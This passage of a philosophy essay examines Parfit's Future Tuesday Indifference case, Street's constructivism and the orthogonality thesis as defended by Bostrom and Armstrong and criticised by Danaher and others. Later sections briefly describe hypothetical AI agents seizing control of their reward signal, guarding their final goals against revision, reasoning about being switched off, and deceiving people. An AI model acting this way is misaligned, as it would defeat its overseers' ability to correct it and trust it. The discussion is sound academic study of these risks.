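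The same restriction causes trouble when ordinary people's values conflict. Street holds that we should start from the values that are most deeply a person's own. She imagines someone who wants a long life but also wants a bowl of chili containing nuts they are allergic to. The long life takes priority because so many of the person's other values depend on it. Greif objects that following this rule of priority isn't a condition of valuing. A smoker who cares more about his health than about smoking, but reasons from his enjoyment of smoking to the conclusion that he needn't live long, is reasoning badly, yet he still values things. Without the rule, his reasons depend on which value he starts from, and Street accepts that there would then be no fact about what his reasons are.

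*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* raises a related problem. A muddled customer judges that she ought to choose the soup over the salad and also that she ought to choose the salad over the soup, and holds neither view very strongly. According to Street, these can't both be real judgements. But then neither produces a reason, and the customer has no reason to choose either dish, though both are nutritious and cheap. The Tuesday man's values never conflict on any one day, so constructivism can determine exactly what he ought to do. It is odd for a theory of reasons to give definite guidance to an imaginary eccentric but none to a hungry person in a muddle.

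### Regret and past mistakes

Greif's objection about regret matters more for the tensed man. Greif imagines Alex, a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who now deeply regrets having joined. Suppose that when he joined, Alex had no false beliefs about other races, but was a racist at heart and had no other values strong enough to count decisively against his racism. Then his values gave him no conclusive reason to stay out of the Klan, and Street's view implies that his regret is mistaken. Greif thinks that people can be right to regret such things. The same problem arises about the future, because on Street's view someone who will change radically can't correctly judge whether to become that later person.

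On Tuesday morning the tensed man regrets the booking he made on Monday, although he knew the facts then and none of his values counted against it. Street's theory therefore implies, implausibly, that he is wrong to think, as the surgeon approaches, that he should have chosen Wednesday. Greif suggests that a constructivist could treat regret as an expression of someone's present values rather than a judgment about the past, but replies that she would then have to explain why it seems so clearly to be about the past. Sobel's subjectivism avoids the problem, because it holds that the man's Tuesday concerns already give him a reason on Monday. But Street could adopt Sobel's principle only if nobody could value anything without accepting it, and the tensed man seems to value things without accepting it.

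Indy and the tenseless man have no such regrets, so this objection doesn't affect them, but another of Greif's does. He points out that on Street's view, a person who wrongly gives up one of his values acquires new reasons as a result. Suppose the tenseless man used to mind pain on every day of the week, but one evening he reasoned badly, concluded that Tuesdays didn't count, and lost his concern about Tuesday pain. Before this mistake he had a reason to avoid Tuesday's agony. Afterwards he has none, unless something else he values supports the old concern. Greif thinks it is harder to take one's reasons seriously if they may depend on errors like this. A constructivist can answer that people acquire their values through all kinds of accidents, including mistakes. But this answer is least convincing about someone's own agony, because we are inclined to think that he still has a reason to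 avoid it after making such an error.

### Caligula and the grass counter

In a 1999 discussion of the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose values fit together perfectly and who aims to make others suffer as much as he can. Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, holds that anyone who meets the formal conditions of having values will end up with the same moral reasons, even if he starts out like Caligula. Street, a Humean constructivist, thinks there is no such guarantee, and on her view this Caligula has conclusive reason to torture people for fun. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says some philosophers regard this result as a serious drawback. Greif takes Street's theory to cover all normative facts, including facts about what is right, so he says it also makes Caligula's conduct right.

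In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and who supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls said that we would first look for another explanation, such as a neurosis. But if the man really enjoys this and nothing else, and can't change, then a rational plan for his life will centre on counting grass. Rawls was discussing the man's good rather than his reasons, but Street's theory similarly implies that if counting grass is what he values, he has most reason to do it.

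Most people can accept this about the grass counter, with some pity, but not about Caligula. The Tuesday man falls somewhere in between. People would call him irrational but not evil. They would call Caligula evil long before they called him irrational, and many would call the grass counter neither evil nor irrational.

A realist can explain these differences by what is at stake. The grass counter loses friendship and music, but nothing terrible happens to him or anybody else. The other two cause agony. Street can also explain the differences, because we care a great deal about agony and very little about how other people spend their time in parks. She can add that Caligula's victims want him to stop. On her view, their wanting this doesn't settle what *he* has reason to do, but the rest of us, given our values, have excellent reasons to stop him.

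According to Angra Mainyu, a commenter on exapologist's blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*, Street has another reply about Caligula. She asks us to set aside our linguistic intuitions about strictly moral reasons, because moral reasons may differ from a person's reasons overall. Someone who insists that Caligula has a reason not to torture may only be noticing that torture is wrong. Perhaps it is wrong and Caligula has no reason to care. The commenter adds the example of aliens who hunt humans for sport, and it does seem easier to say that the aliens do wrong but don't overlook any reason they have.

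The commenter Angra Mainyu sees a difficulty in this. If torture is wrong whatever anybody values, then at least some moral truths don't depend on our attitudes. But Street's evolutionary argument against realism targeted evaluative truths that don't depend on our attitudes, and her examples included claims about right and wrong. She would have to say that moral truths aren't evaluative in her sense, and then they would give people no reason to do anything. Angra Mainyu isn't sure that this is a problem. Many subjectivists already accept something similar, that an amoralist may have no reason to be moral.

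The Tuesday man is a harder case for Street than Caligula, though Caligula is more shocking. The tenseless man harms nobody else, and he doesn't object later, once he knows the date. Hardly anybody thinks he is acting immorally. So when people say that he has a reason to choose Wednesday, they can't be confusing an overall reason with a moral one. The reply about Caligula therefore doesn't help Street.

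Other Humeans leave room to criticize such people by basing reasons on more than one person's values. Julia Driver, in a chapter of Kirchin's *Reading Parfit* (2017), objects that Parfit treats Hume as a mere formalist. She reads Hume as also committed to norms that all humans share, whatever their individual quirks, and argues that these norms can depend on human nature without being objectionably arbitrary. exapologist is drawn to a similar view on which basic values belong to a species. On such views, a human with Future Tuesday Indifference might fall short of a human norm, while an alien with the same attitude might not. Maclure, in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, defends a Humean constructivism that adds a test of coherence and gives a role to the shared history in which moralities developed.

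This lets a Humean agree with the common verdict that the man is irrational, but the norm he violates would no longer come from anything he values. Street follows Bernard Williams in thinking that a consideration can be a reason for someone only if he could recognise its force from his own point of view. To a man who doesn't care about his pain on future Tuesdays, a norm that binds him because other humans care about theirs looks much like the realist's demand.

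### Whether the intuition is evidence

Nearly everyone, Street included, can feel drawn to judge the pure Tuesday man irrational. The dispute is over why. Street offers an evolutionary explanation, which she had set out in a more general form in 2006. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* goes through it step by step.

Natural selection had an enormous influence on what human beings value, and Street asks realists how that influence relates to the independent truths they believe in. If there is no relation, selection pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, and many of them could be correct only by luck, so the realist should doubt nearly all her own judgements about reasons. The realist could instead say that selection favoured people who could detect the truth. Street quotes Parfit's suggestion that just as cheetahs were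 selected for speed, we may have been selected for our ability to respond to reasons. She treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one, which she calls the adaptive link account, is better. On that account, certain evaluative judgements helped our ancestors to reproduce by making them respond to their circumstances in useful ways, whether or not the judgements were true.

This account easily explains why the Tuesday man's attitude seems crazy to us. Creatures that avoided injury left more descendants than creatures that didn't. Injuries are as dangerous on one day as on another, and the week is a human convention, so we inherited a concern for future pain that doesn't depend on the day of the week. If our ancestors had developed the cycle that Street gives Indy, ignoring pain one day in seven might seem as natural to us as sleeping at night.

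Constructivists also explain why we mistakenly judge the man irrational. On their view, whether he has a reason depends on his values, not on those of the person judging him. So our horror at Tuesday's agony may be an excellent guide to our own reasons but a poor guide to his. We find it very hard to set our own concern aside when we imagine his situation, and we take his lack of concern for a failure to see something.

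A realist can reply that this explains why we want to avoid pain, but not why we believe that a man has a reason to avoid an agony he doesn't care about. Natural selection required only that our ancestors want to escape pain, which cats do without having any beliefs about reasons, and it is hard to see how the further belief would have helped anyone survive. The reply has some force, but the adaptive link account can treat the belief as a by-product. People who value avoiding pain, and who are used to telling each other what to do, will naturally judge that strangers have reason to avoid it too, and the truth of that judgement still plays no part in explaining why they make it.

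Parfit answered Street and other critics in the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017), where he gave prominence to a view he called Non-Realist Cognitivism. He argued that claims about reasons can be true without being made true by any part of reality that they describe, and he compared them to the truths of arithmetic, which hold even if numbers don't exist as objects. This helps against people who find it incredible that evolved animals could be in touch with a separate realm of values, because the view doesn't require one. It helps less against Street. Even if it is true, in Parfit's sense, that we all have a reason to avoid agony on Tuesdays, we can still ask why selection should have led us to that view rather than to Indy's. In arithmetic there is at least the start of an answer, since an animal that miscounts the lions entering a cave is likely to be eaten. But someone who had a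 false view about his reasons would have done just as well if he avoided injury just as reliably.

Chappell also defends the realist in the comments on his post *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018). A reader, Brandon, objects that the causes of our normative beliefs give us no reason to think such beliefs justifiable, and that only other beliefs of the same kind could justify them. Chappell replies that it is excessively sceptical to demand that we defend all our normative beliefs at once without using any of them. We can test a few of them against the rest, but the whole system is never open to dispute at once. Alternatively, what matters is what the system itself is like, including whether it fits the facts. The judgement about the Tuesday man fits our other beliefs very well, since it agrees with what nearly everybody thinks about agony on Wednesdays. But if Indy's descendants tested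 their beliefs in the same way, theirs would pass too.

The strength of the intuition doesn't give either side much support, because both expect it to be strong. Realists say that we are noticing a reason, while Street says that we are projecting a concern. Her account of where the intuition came from is simpler, but her argument works equally well against every other judgement about independent reasons, so it gives no special grounds for doubting this one. Guardo also points out a gap in the argument. The idea that there are objective truths about reasons which we mostly can't know is unattractive but coherent, and it isn't clear why its unattractiveness should count as evidence against it.

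He also questions who has to accept Street's argument. She has claimed that every possible point of view, including a realist's, supports constructivism. But she is also a constructivist about reasons for belief, so on her view what people ought to believe depends on their own standards for belief. Guardo imagines Shannon, who doesn't think that competing scientific hypotheses should be judged by their simplicity or explanatory power. Street's comparison between the tracking account and the adaptive link account gives Shannon no reason to give up realism, and she could have conclusive reason to remain a realist. Her standards for evidence are strange but coherent, like Caligula's attitude to suffering. Greif similarly concludes that perhaps he should believe in constructivism and his reader should not.

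Guardo doesn't think this matters much in practice, because actual realists accept the usual scientific standards. That seems right about Parfit, who wouldn't have wanted Shannon's support. But plenty of realists who accept those standards also treat a firm judgement about a clear case as evidence about reasons. On Street's theory they may be right to, if that standard survives scrutiny in light of everything else they value in belief. Street would have to show, from their own commitments, that they should give up their judgement about Tuesday's agony in favour of the evolutionary story.

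## Why Bostrom counts the man as intelligent either way

Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on whether Parfit or Street is right. He quotes Parfit's description because the man seems to threaten the orthogonality thesis. If some preferences are irrational in themselves, a perfectly rational agent can't have them, and perhaps a highly intelligent agent can't either. Bostrom doesn't dispute the first step, but he rejects the second. He says we "need take no stand" on whether the man is irrational, so long as we grant that he isn't necessarily unintelligent. The man may lack some sensitivity to objective reasons and still be excellent at predicting, planning and choosing means.

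Bostrom claims only that the man is not a counterexample to the thesis, not that he is evidence for it. One brilliant man with Future Tuesday Indifference would be enough to support this claim, even if everyone else who had it were unintelligent.

Bostrom chooses intelligence over rationality because he wants to predict what different systems would do. Suppose a hospital administrator wants to guess which day the man will ask for. She needs to know what he cares about and how good he is at getting it. If Parfit told her that the man was irrational, she would have no reason to change her guess, unless she also thought he would notice the fault and correct it. Even without knowing about Tuesdays, she could predict that he will probably want an accurate calendar, whatever else he wants. Bostrom grants that it can matter whether a system acts prudently or morally, but he warns that a system could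 fail by those standards and still be very powerful.

Bostrom treats morality the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them will act on them, an agent might lack the faculty needed to understand them and still be excellent at means-ends reasoning.

### If beliefs can motivate

If the Humean theory of motivation is true, no belief the man gains through his intelligence could by itself make him care about Tuesdays. The theory would support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but he doesn't rely on it. He gives three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate people by themselves. John Danaher criticised all three in a 2012 blog post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*.

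The first is that an agent's standing desires may be strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce. On Monday the man might believe he ought to choose Wednesday and feel some pull towards it, but book Tuesday anyway because he so dislikes the thought of pain on Wednesday. Danaher replies that if moral beliefs motivate at all, they probably do so very strongly, because a moral belief gives a person a decisive reason. But people can think a reason decisive and feel only a faint pull, as when someone stays up late on a work night despite believing they should go to bed.

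The override does change Parfit's case, though. The man's aversion to even the mildest pain on another day would have to outweigh the pull of his belief about an agony on a future Tuesday. That pull, however faint, would still affect his choice when nothing opposed it. If he were offered an agonising operation or a mild one, both on a future Tuesday, he would take the mild one, whereas Parfit's man wouldn't care. So the first way gives us someone who isn't quite indifferent but nearly always acts like Parfit's man, which is good enough for predicting what he will book.

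Second, great intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs. To plan well, the man has to know how much each operation would hurt and when the surgeon is free, but he doesn't have to believe that Tuesday's pain is a reason to avoid Tuesday. A realist will say that he is missing a truth, but missing it doesn't hinder anything he cares about on Monday. Bostrom notes that in formal models, information is valuable only to the extent that it improves an agent's decisions. If the truth about Tuesday wouldn't change the man's booking, it has no value to him. Bostrom also expects agents to protect their final goals, so if the truth would change the man's goals, he has some reason on Monday to avoid learning it.

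In 2012 Danaher thought that having accurate beliefs was part of intelligence. He was less sure in a 2014 post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, where he compared Bostrom's claim to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favors survival and need not favor true belief. A machine might likewise achieve its goals without having true beliefs about everything. Danaher concluded that Bostrom's claim would be hard to refute if it meant only that intelligence may not bring true beliefs in the areas where we would like it to.

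The blog post *The domain of orthogonality* argues that Bostrom's way out covers fewer agents than it seems to. To predict people, an agent must know the morals that guide them. So if moral truths motivate whoever understands them, no superintelligent agent could pursue a goal that harms people and requires predicting them. The man faces a similar problem if he has to persuade a reluctant surgeon to operate on Tuesday, since he must foresee her horror. But he can know that she thinks Tuesday's agony matters without thinking so himself, just as a historian can work out what an astrologer would have advised without believing in astrology. The post concedes that implicit knowledge of moral truths might not be enough to motivate an agent.

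The third way is to build a system so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire, which would leave it with no moral beliefs to motivate it. Danaher complains that this merely restates the thesis, because Bostrom adds that someone would have to be able to construct the system to pursue any given final goal. The complaint is fair, since Bostrom doesn't explain how anyone would do that, although building such a system is easy on a small scale.

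### A planner with three goals

Suppose a program has to pick a day for a procedure. It forecasts a pain of 3 on Monday, 9 on Tuesday and 5 on Wednesday, multiplies each forecast by a weight for that day, and picks the day with the lowest result.

| Goal | Weights for Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday | Weighted pain | Day picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least pain | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 9, 5 | Monday |
| Least pain, ignoring Tuesday | 1, 0, 1 | 3, 0, 5 | Tuesday |
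| Most pain | −1, −1, −1 | −3, −9, −5 | Tuesday |

The program forecasts, multiplies and compares in the same way each time. Only the weights differ, so it can choose the Tuesday booking without its search being any worse.

Better forecasts help with all three goals, but which forecasts help depends on the goal. If the goal ignores Tuesday's pain, it helps to learn that a Tuesday procedure would also leave a pain of 4 on Wednesday. The weighted pain for Tuesday then goes up from 0 to 4, so the program switches to Monday and does better by 1. If the goal is least pain, it helps to learn that Monday's pain will really be 7, because the program then switches to Wednesday and reduces the pain by 2. If the goal is most pain, it helps to learn that Wednesday's pain will really be 12. The only useless forecast is of Tuesday's own pain when the goal ignores Tuesday, because the program would make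 the same choice whether that pain was 9 or 900.

The booking alone doesn't reveal the goal, since two of the three goals lead to a Tuesday booking. If the clinic closes on Tuesdays, the program that ignores Tuesday pain picks Monday and the pain seeker picks Wednesday. An observer who knew the goal and the quality of the forecasts could have predicted these choices.

*The domain of orthogonality* objects that Parfit's man is a very poor planner if his goal is to suffer as little as possible over his life. By that standard, booking Tuesday gives him 9 units of pain when he could have had 3. But the program that ignores Tuesday has forecast the 9 correctly, and it would pick Monday if someone changed the Tuesday weight to 1. A program that gives Tuesday full weight but wrongly forecasts no pain that day would also book Tuesday, and would keep doing so until someone corrected the forecast.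 That program is bad at prediction, which makes it less intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Parfit's man doesn't make that error.

Fixed weights fit the tenseless man better than the tensed one, whose weight for Tuesday returns to 1 when the day arrives. Formal models can also handle changing weights. In *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter let an agent's weights on future rewards change as it ages, and proved that a rational policy exists even for an agent that knows its weights are time-inconsistent.

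### Armstrong's constructions

A program that compares three numbers isn't intelligent, so a critic could object that goals and skill are independent only in simple systems. Stuart Armstrong, who was Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, tries to show in *General Purpose Intelligence* that they remain independent in more capable ones.

Stuart Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, because of exceptions like those Bostrom allows. For example, an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't function. So Armstrong defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is of feasible complexity and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. Ignoring pain on Tuesdays is a simple goal that doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence, so it qualifies.

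Armstrong's first construction uses AIXI, an idealised agent defined mathematically by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, and gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit in the program's length. It revises these weights as it observes the world, and acts to maximise the total reward it expects. The definition doesn't specify what the rewards are for. Armstrong therefore argues that we can turn any measurable goal into a reward signal and get an extremely capable agent that pursues it. We could, for instance, reward low pain on every day except Tuesday.

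Armstrong calls AIXI the theoretically best agent of its kind, but its behaviour depends on the reference machine used to measure the length of programs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI expect no reward ever again if it departs from some arbitrary routine. It then keeps to the routine unless it expects very little reward from doing so. This failure comes from AIXI's starting beliefs rather than its goal, so it gives no reason to think that an ordinary goal is safer than one that ignores Tuesday. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, still place AIXI at the far end of the continuum of machine intelligence.

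Another gap is that an AIXI rewarded for painless Wednesdays is, strictly speaking, pursuing the rewards, and might do better by seizing control of the reward signal. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, remove the reward and let the agent maximise a utility function defined on its whole history of actions and observations. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make very little difference to the utility.

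Some goals fail this test. In one of their examples, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 2 gives a half and pressing at step 10 gives nine tenths, so waiting one more step is always better and there is no best plan. Future Tuesday Indifference doesn't cause this problem. If each day's pain is bounded and later days count for progressively less, the total is continuous whether or not it includes Tuesdays.

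AIXI is incomputable, so Armstrong next asks whether such agents could exist in our world. He imagines an agent with AIXI's impossible resources whose task is to design a real machine that will pursue its goal. He says it doesn't matter that the designer couldn't exist, because if it succeeds, the machine could exist. But the argument depends on the designer succeeding, and a critic who thinks no efficient machine could have the goal will say that it fails.

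Armstrong replies that this critic must also believe three other things: that a human society with vast resources and a million years would fail to build such a machine, that neither reinforcement learning nor evolutionary pressure could ever produce one, and that a rich society that badly wanted to achieve the goal itself, without building anything, couldn't do it. He finds these claims extraordinarily strong. For the Tuesday goal, the last one is plainly false. A well-funded hospital could minimise one patient's pain on the other six days by moving every painful procedure to a Tuesday, and its staff would not need to share his attitude.

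Armstrong uses the same idea to design artificial agents. People will do almost anything with a gun to their head, and the threat doesn't make them less intelligent. So he suggests combining the threatened agent and the gun wielder in a single program, in which one part plans and another penalises it for failing to advance the goal. He also considers an Oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions. Anyone with an Oracle could ask what would happen on each of three days, get the answers 3, 9 and 5, and multiply Tuesday's 9 by 0 and the others by 1. A superintelligent planner that ignores Tuesday would be impossible only if the Oracle or the multiplication were impossible.

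A critic can object to an imagined case by saying that we don't know whether it could exist. To object to Armstrong's argument, she has to say which component couldn't be built or why the components wouldn't work together. This is the main thing his argument adds to Parfit's. But it relies on a thin notion of a goal, since Armstrong counts an agent as having one if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. By that test the hospital has the Tuesday goal, although nobody there has the man's indifference. This isn't a problem for Bostrom, because he is asking what systems would do, but Armstrong's argument tells us little about whether a person could feel as Parfit's man feels.

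### Whether the thesis is true by definition

Danaher accused Bostrom of playing "a dubious definitional game", arguing that the man stops being a problem for the thesis only because of how Bostrom defines "intelligence". Danaher suspected that Parfit's example works, if it works at all, because a very skilled planner couldn't sustain the indifference. He suggested that the indifference might conflict with the man's other desires, with his beliefs about his own future, or with a principle of choice that requires some concern for one's future self.

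The charge is partly right, since a strange final goal can't in itself make anybody less intelligent in Bostrom's sense. In his 2014 post, Danaher compared this to how economists use "rational". They ask whether someone's preferences are logically ordered and whether he acts on them, so someone like Rawls's grass counter can qualify as rational, though some philosophers would call him irrational. Bostrom's sense is closer to the economists', but it also requires great skill at getting what one wants.

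But a definition doesn't settle whether the skill and the goal will be found together. If "tall" refers only to height, a light person can be tall, but whether any tall, light people exist is still a factual question. Danaher's suspicion raises the same kind of question, since perhaps anyone who planned brilliantly would stop ignoring Tuesdays. Bostrom's definition doesn't rule this out, so it was unfair to treat the thesis as safe from Danaher's point. But Danaher also has to explain what would make the planner change. The three-day program's search couldn't alter the 0, though something in a person who reflects on his own desires might change his indifference to Tuesdays.

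Danaher also asks whether some goals might be impossible for a very intelligent system, just as others are too complicated for an unintelligent one. They might be, but we know that the unintelligent system fails because it lacks memory, and those who expect a very intelligent system to fail need a reason too. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers one kind of reason. It argues that evolved intelligence is never free of values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a claim about how real minds work, so Bostrom can't dismiss it by appealing to his definition of intelligence. But it doesn't obviously make the Tuesday goal impossible, because an agent indifferent to future Tuesdays could learn whatever that goal required and neglect the rest.

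Armstrong admits that the thesis is trivially true of an AI made of a planner and a separate utility function, because its designers could write a different function. He therefore spends most of his paper on systems without that separation, such as neural networks and human beings. He also points out that some people deny the thesis, including András Kornai, who starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' freedom and well-being.

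*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes several claims that people call the orthogonality thesis. The weakest is that a highly intelligent agent could in theory have almost any goal. A stronger one is that there is a substantial chance that advanced AI will have goals hostile to us. The strongest is that knowing how intelligent an agent is tells us almost nothing about its goals. The post argues that Bostrom and Armstrong defend only the weakest claim, but that their language encourages readers to believe the others. To a statistician, for example, "orthogonal" suggests "uncorrelated". In an informal poll that the post reports, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. When the question was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. These samples are so small that they show only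 that some readers are confused.

The post is right that the Tuesday case can't support the stronger claims, because showing that a brilliant planner could ignore Tuesdays doesn't show how many brilliant planners will. If nearly every developer tries to build machines with humane goals, and this isn't much harder than building other kinds, then most capable machines could have humane goals even though Parfit's man is possible. Whether it is much harder depends on training methods, and a thought experiment can't settle that.

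The post goes too far when it says that the weak claim has almost no practical relevance. Some people do infer from a machine's intelligence that it will be good, and the weak claim blocks that inference. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the claim at about the right strength when it says that a trained system's skill at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Danaher reached a similar practical conclusion in 2014. He was still inclined to believe a version of the objection that moral beliefs motivate, but he was uncertain of it. He thought the possible harm from superintelligent machines was great enough that we should proceed for now as if the orthogonality thesis were true.

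## The claim that enough intelligence would end the preference

Danaher suspected that a very skilled planner couldn't go on ignoring Tuesdays, but he only sketched what might make it stop. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), thinks it would stop because it would see its mistake. He argues that Parfit's man, if fully rational, would recognise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and would start caring about his pains equally. Similarly, he argues that a machine ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would conclude that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would stop pursuing them.

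The argument has three steps.

1. Some things are worth caring about and others are not, whatever anyone happens to want.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would find out which things are worth caring about.
3. Once it had found out, it would care about them.

The first step is moral realism. Bentham's Bulldog is about 85% confident in it and accepts that his argument fails without it. He is about 50% confident in the orthogonality thesis, which implies that he thinks steps 2 and 3 are jointly about 59% likely if realism is true. Another realist could easily be less sure of those two steps. Someone equally confident in realism who gave each of them a one-in-three chance would put the whole argument at about 9%.

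Bentham's Bulldog doesn't claim that a brilliant agent with the preference is impossible. He agreed with a commenter, Brendan Mooney, that the real issue was how probable such agents are, since a very smart being could in principle be wrong about almost any particular fact. He is arguing against what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the "practical version" of the orthogonality thesis. Aaronson points out that a paperclip maximiser clever enough to deceive everybody would have mastered human moral philosophy, yet would never use it to question its own goal. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but doesn't think it is trivial. So even if Bentham's Bulldog's argument succeeded, Bostrom's claim about logical possibility could still be true, but it would be a poor guide to what very intelligent machines will want.

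### General and instrumental intelligence

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) traces the disagreement to Hume, who held that values are independent of rationality, and Kant, who held that some values are more rational than others. If Kant is right, and intelligence and rationality go together closely enough, an intelligent system might reject the values its makers gave it as irrational. Kant also thought that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If he is right about that too, an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, would bring a "morality explosion".

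Chalmers sees several ways this could fail. Greater intelligence might not bring greater rationality. Kant's idea of rationality might already include morality, so a machine could be extremely intelligent without being rational in his sense. And even if intelligence does constrain values, it might not push them towards morality. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain, and he warns against assuming that Hume's picture is right just because it is easy to program. He accepts that designers can keep a system's goals separate from its reasoning, at least in limited systems, as the three-day planner keeps its weights separate from its forecasts. But he doesn't think it is obvious that all AIs will work like that, that people do, or that it is an effective way to build AI.

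Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that writers on AI risk switch between two senses of "intelligence" without noticing. They reconstruct the usual argument from two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about losing control concerns general intelligence, the human kind and more of it, and the premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, Bostrom's sense of the word. Because the meaning changes between the premises, the argument doesn't establish its conclusion.

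Müller and Cannon then try to use one sense of "intelligence" throughout. Suppose it is instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go far better than any human, has plenty of that, but it threatens nobody because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to realise something about that world, such as that it can't win if someone switches it off. It seems arbitrary to them to suppose that a program could realise this but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. If we use general intelligence throughout instead, we should expect the system to reflect on its goals and perhaps revise them, because humans do.

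Parfit's man is much more like a human than like a Go program. He understands calendars, surgeons and his own mind, so he can ask whether he is right to be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. What would he conclude?

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to reach it as a conclusion. A superintelligent system can consider whatever we can. But intelligence also helps an agent avoid false beliefs, so a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether an agent whose goal is to win at Go will conclude that killing everyone is bad, apart from any effect on its winning, therefore depends on whether that is true. Häggström says it is false if "bad" means bad by the agent's own goal. Similarly, if "better"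 means better by the man's concerns on Monday, the Tuesday booking is better, and further thought will only make him surer of it.

He also describes why an agent would seldom revise a final goal. It would judge any new goal by the one it already has. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would ask which choice leads to more paperclips. The same reasoning applies to the man. On Monday he sees that if he began to care about future Tuesdays, he would book Wednesday and suffer a pain he now wants to avoid. On Tuesday he hates the pain he is in, but caring about next Tuesday's pain would not relieve it, and would make him accept more pain on other days. So, judged by his own preferences, he never has a reason to start caring about future Tuesdays.

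A bargain could still change him. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures the paperclip maximiser, threatens to destroy it and every paperclip it can find, and promises a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser agrees to rewrite its goal. The maximiser accepts because this will lead to more paperclips. If the man could alter himself at will, he would likewise give up his indifference in return for being spared all pain on the other six days, without having learned anything about whether pain on Tuesdays matters.

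All this fits an agent with a single, fixed standard better than it fits people. Müller and Cannon mention an adult who plays chess with a young child and may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and so let the child win. The adult can do this because he cares about more than chess and uses one concern to limit another. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow view in a similar way, Häggström answered that if it did, maximising paperclips had not been its goal. Häggström has since admitted that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that agents can have stable final goals, which is part of what the critics doubt.

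Müller and Cannon are right that a system able to outwit us could think about its final goals, but that thinking need not change them. Häggström says that for it to do so, moral realism must be true, and any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn the moral truth and be compelled to act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. The argument about the Tuesday man depends on the same assumptions. Häggström is sceptical of the combination, though he thinks everyone should give it some probability between zero and one.

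Even if intelligent reflection leads to shared values, some powerful machines might not reflect. According to an essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2015), Kant's convergence would cover only rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values. A myopic machine might still be superintelligent in practice, meaning extremely efficient at getting what it wants.

### Whether he would see that Tuesdays don't matter

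The commenter yefreitor thought that Bentham's Bulldog had misunderstood the point of Parfit's example. According to yefreitor, the man isn't ignorant or stupid, and he acts exactly in line with what he would want after reflection. His only fault is that he wants something ridiculous. It is circular to argue against the orthogonality thesis by assuming that a sufficiently intelligent agent would be rational in Parfit's sense, because the thesis leaves open whether intelligence brings that sort of rationality.

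The charge is fair as far as the example goes. Parfit's argument against subjectivism works only if the man could think clearly and still be indifferent. If clear thinking always ended the indifference, subjectivists could agree that he has a reason to avoid Tuesday's agony. A realist who uses the example against both subjectivism and Bostrom must therefore say that intelligence includes something more than knowing the facts and thinking clearly about them, such as an ability to recognise reasons.

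Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar claim. He expects superintelligent machines to avoid the preference for the same reason they will be good at reasoning in general, and he has arguments for this that don't rely on the Tuesday case.

He regards instrumental rationality as one part of general rationality. He says we have no more reason to expect a machine to be rational only about means than to expect it to be rational about everything except black holes. But a machine that reasoned badly about black holes would make wrong predictions about them, and it could learn from its errors. The man's indifference never leads him to a wrong prediction, because he correctly expects the agony he will feel on Tuesday.

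Another argument draws on evolution, which shaped our ancestors to reproduce and yet produced people who can work out that the Tuesday man is irrational. This would be better evidence if we had started out like him, but we hate pain on every day before we do any philosophy, and so do other animals. A more useful example is Parfit's preference for having agony behind him, which he came to think he couldn't justify. Reflection can evidently turn someone's judgement against a strong natural inclination. But Parfit reached that judgement from something he already believed, that a pain is no less bad because of when it happens.

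The most interesting argument compares morality with mathematics. To take over the world, a machine would have to know calculus and some modal facts (facts about what is possible or necessary), such as that there cannot be a married bachelor. People don't discover such facts by observation. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if a machine can discover them by thinking, it should be able to discover that suffering is bad in the same way.

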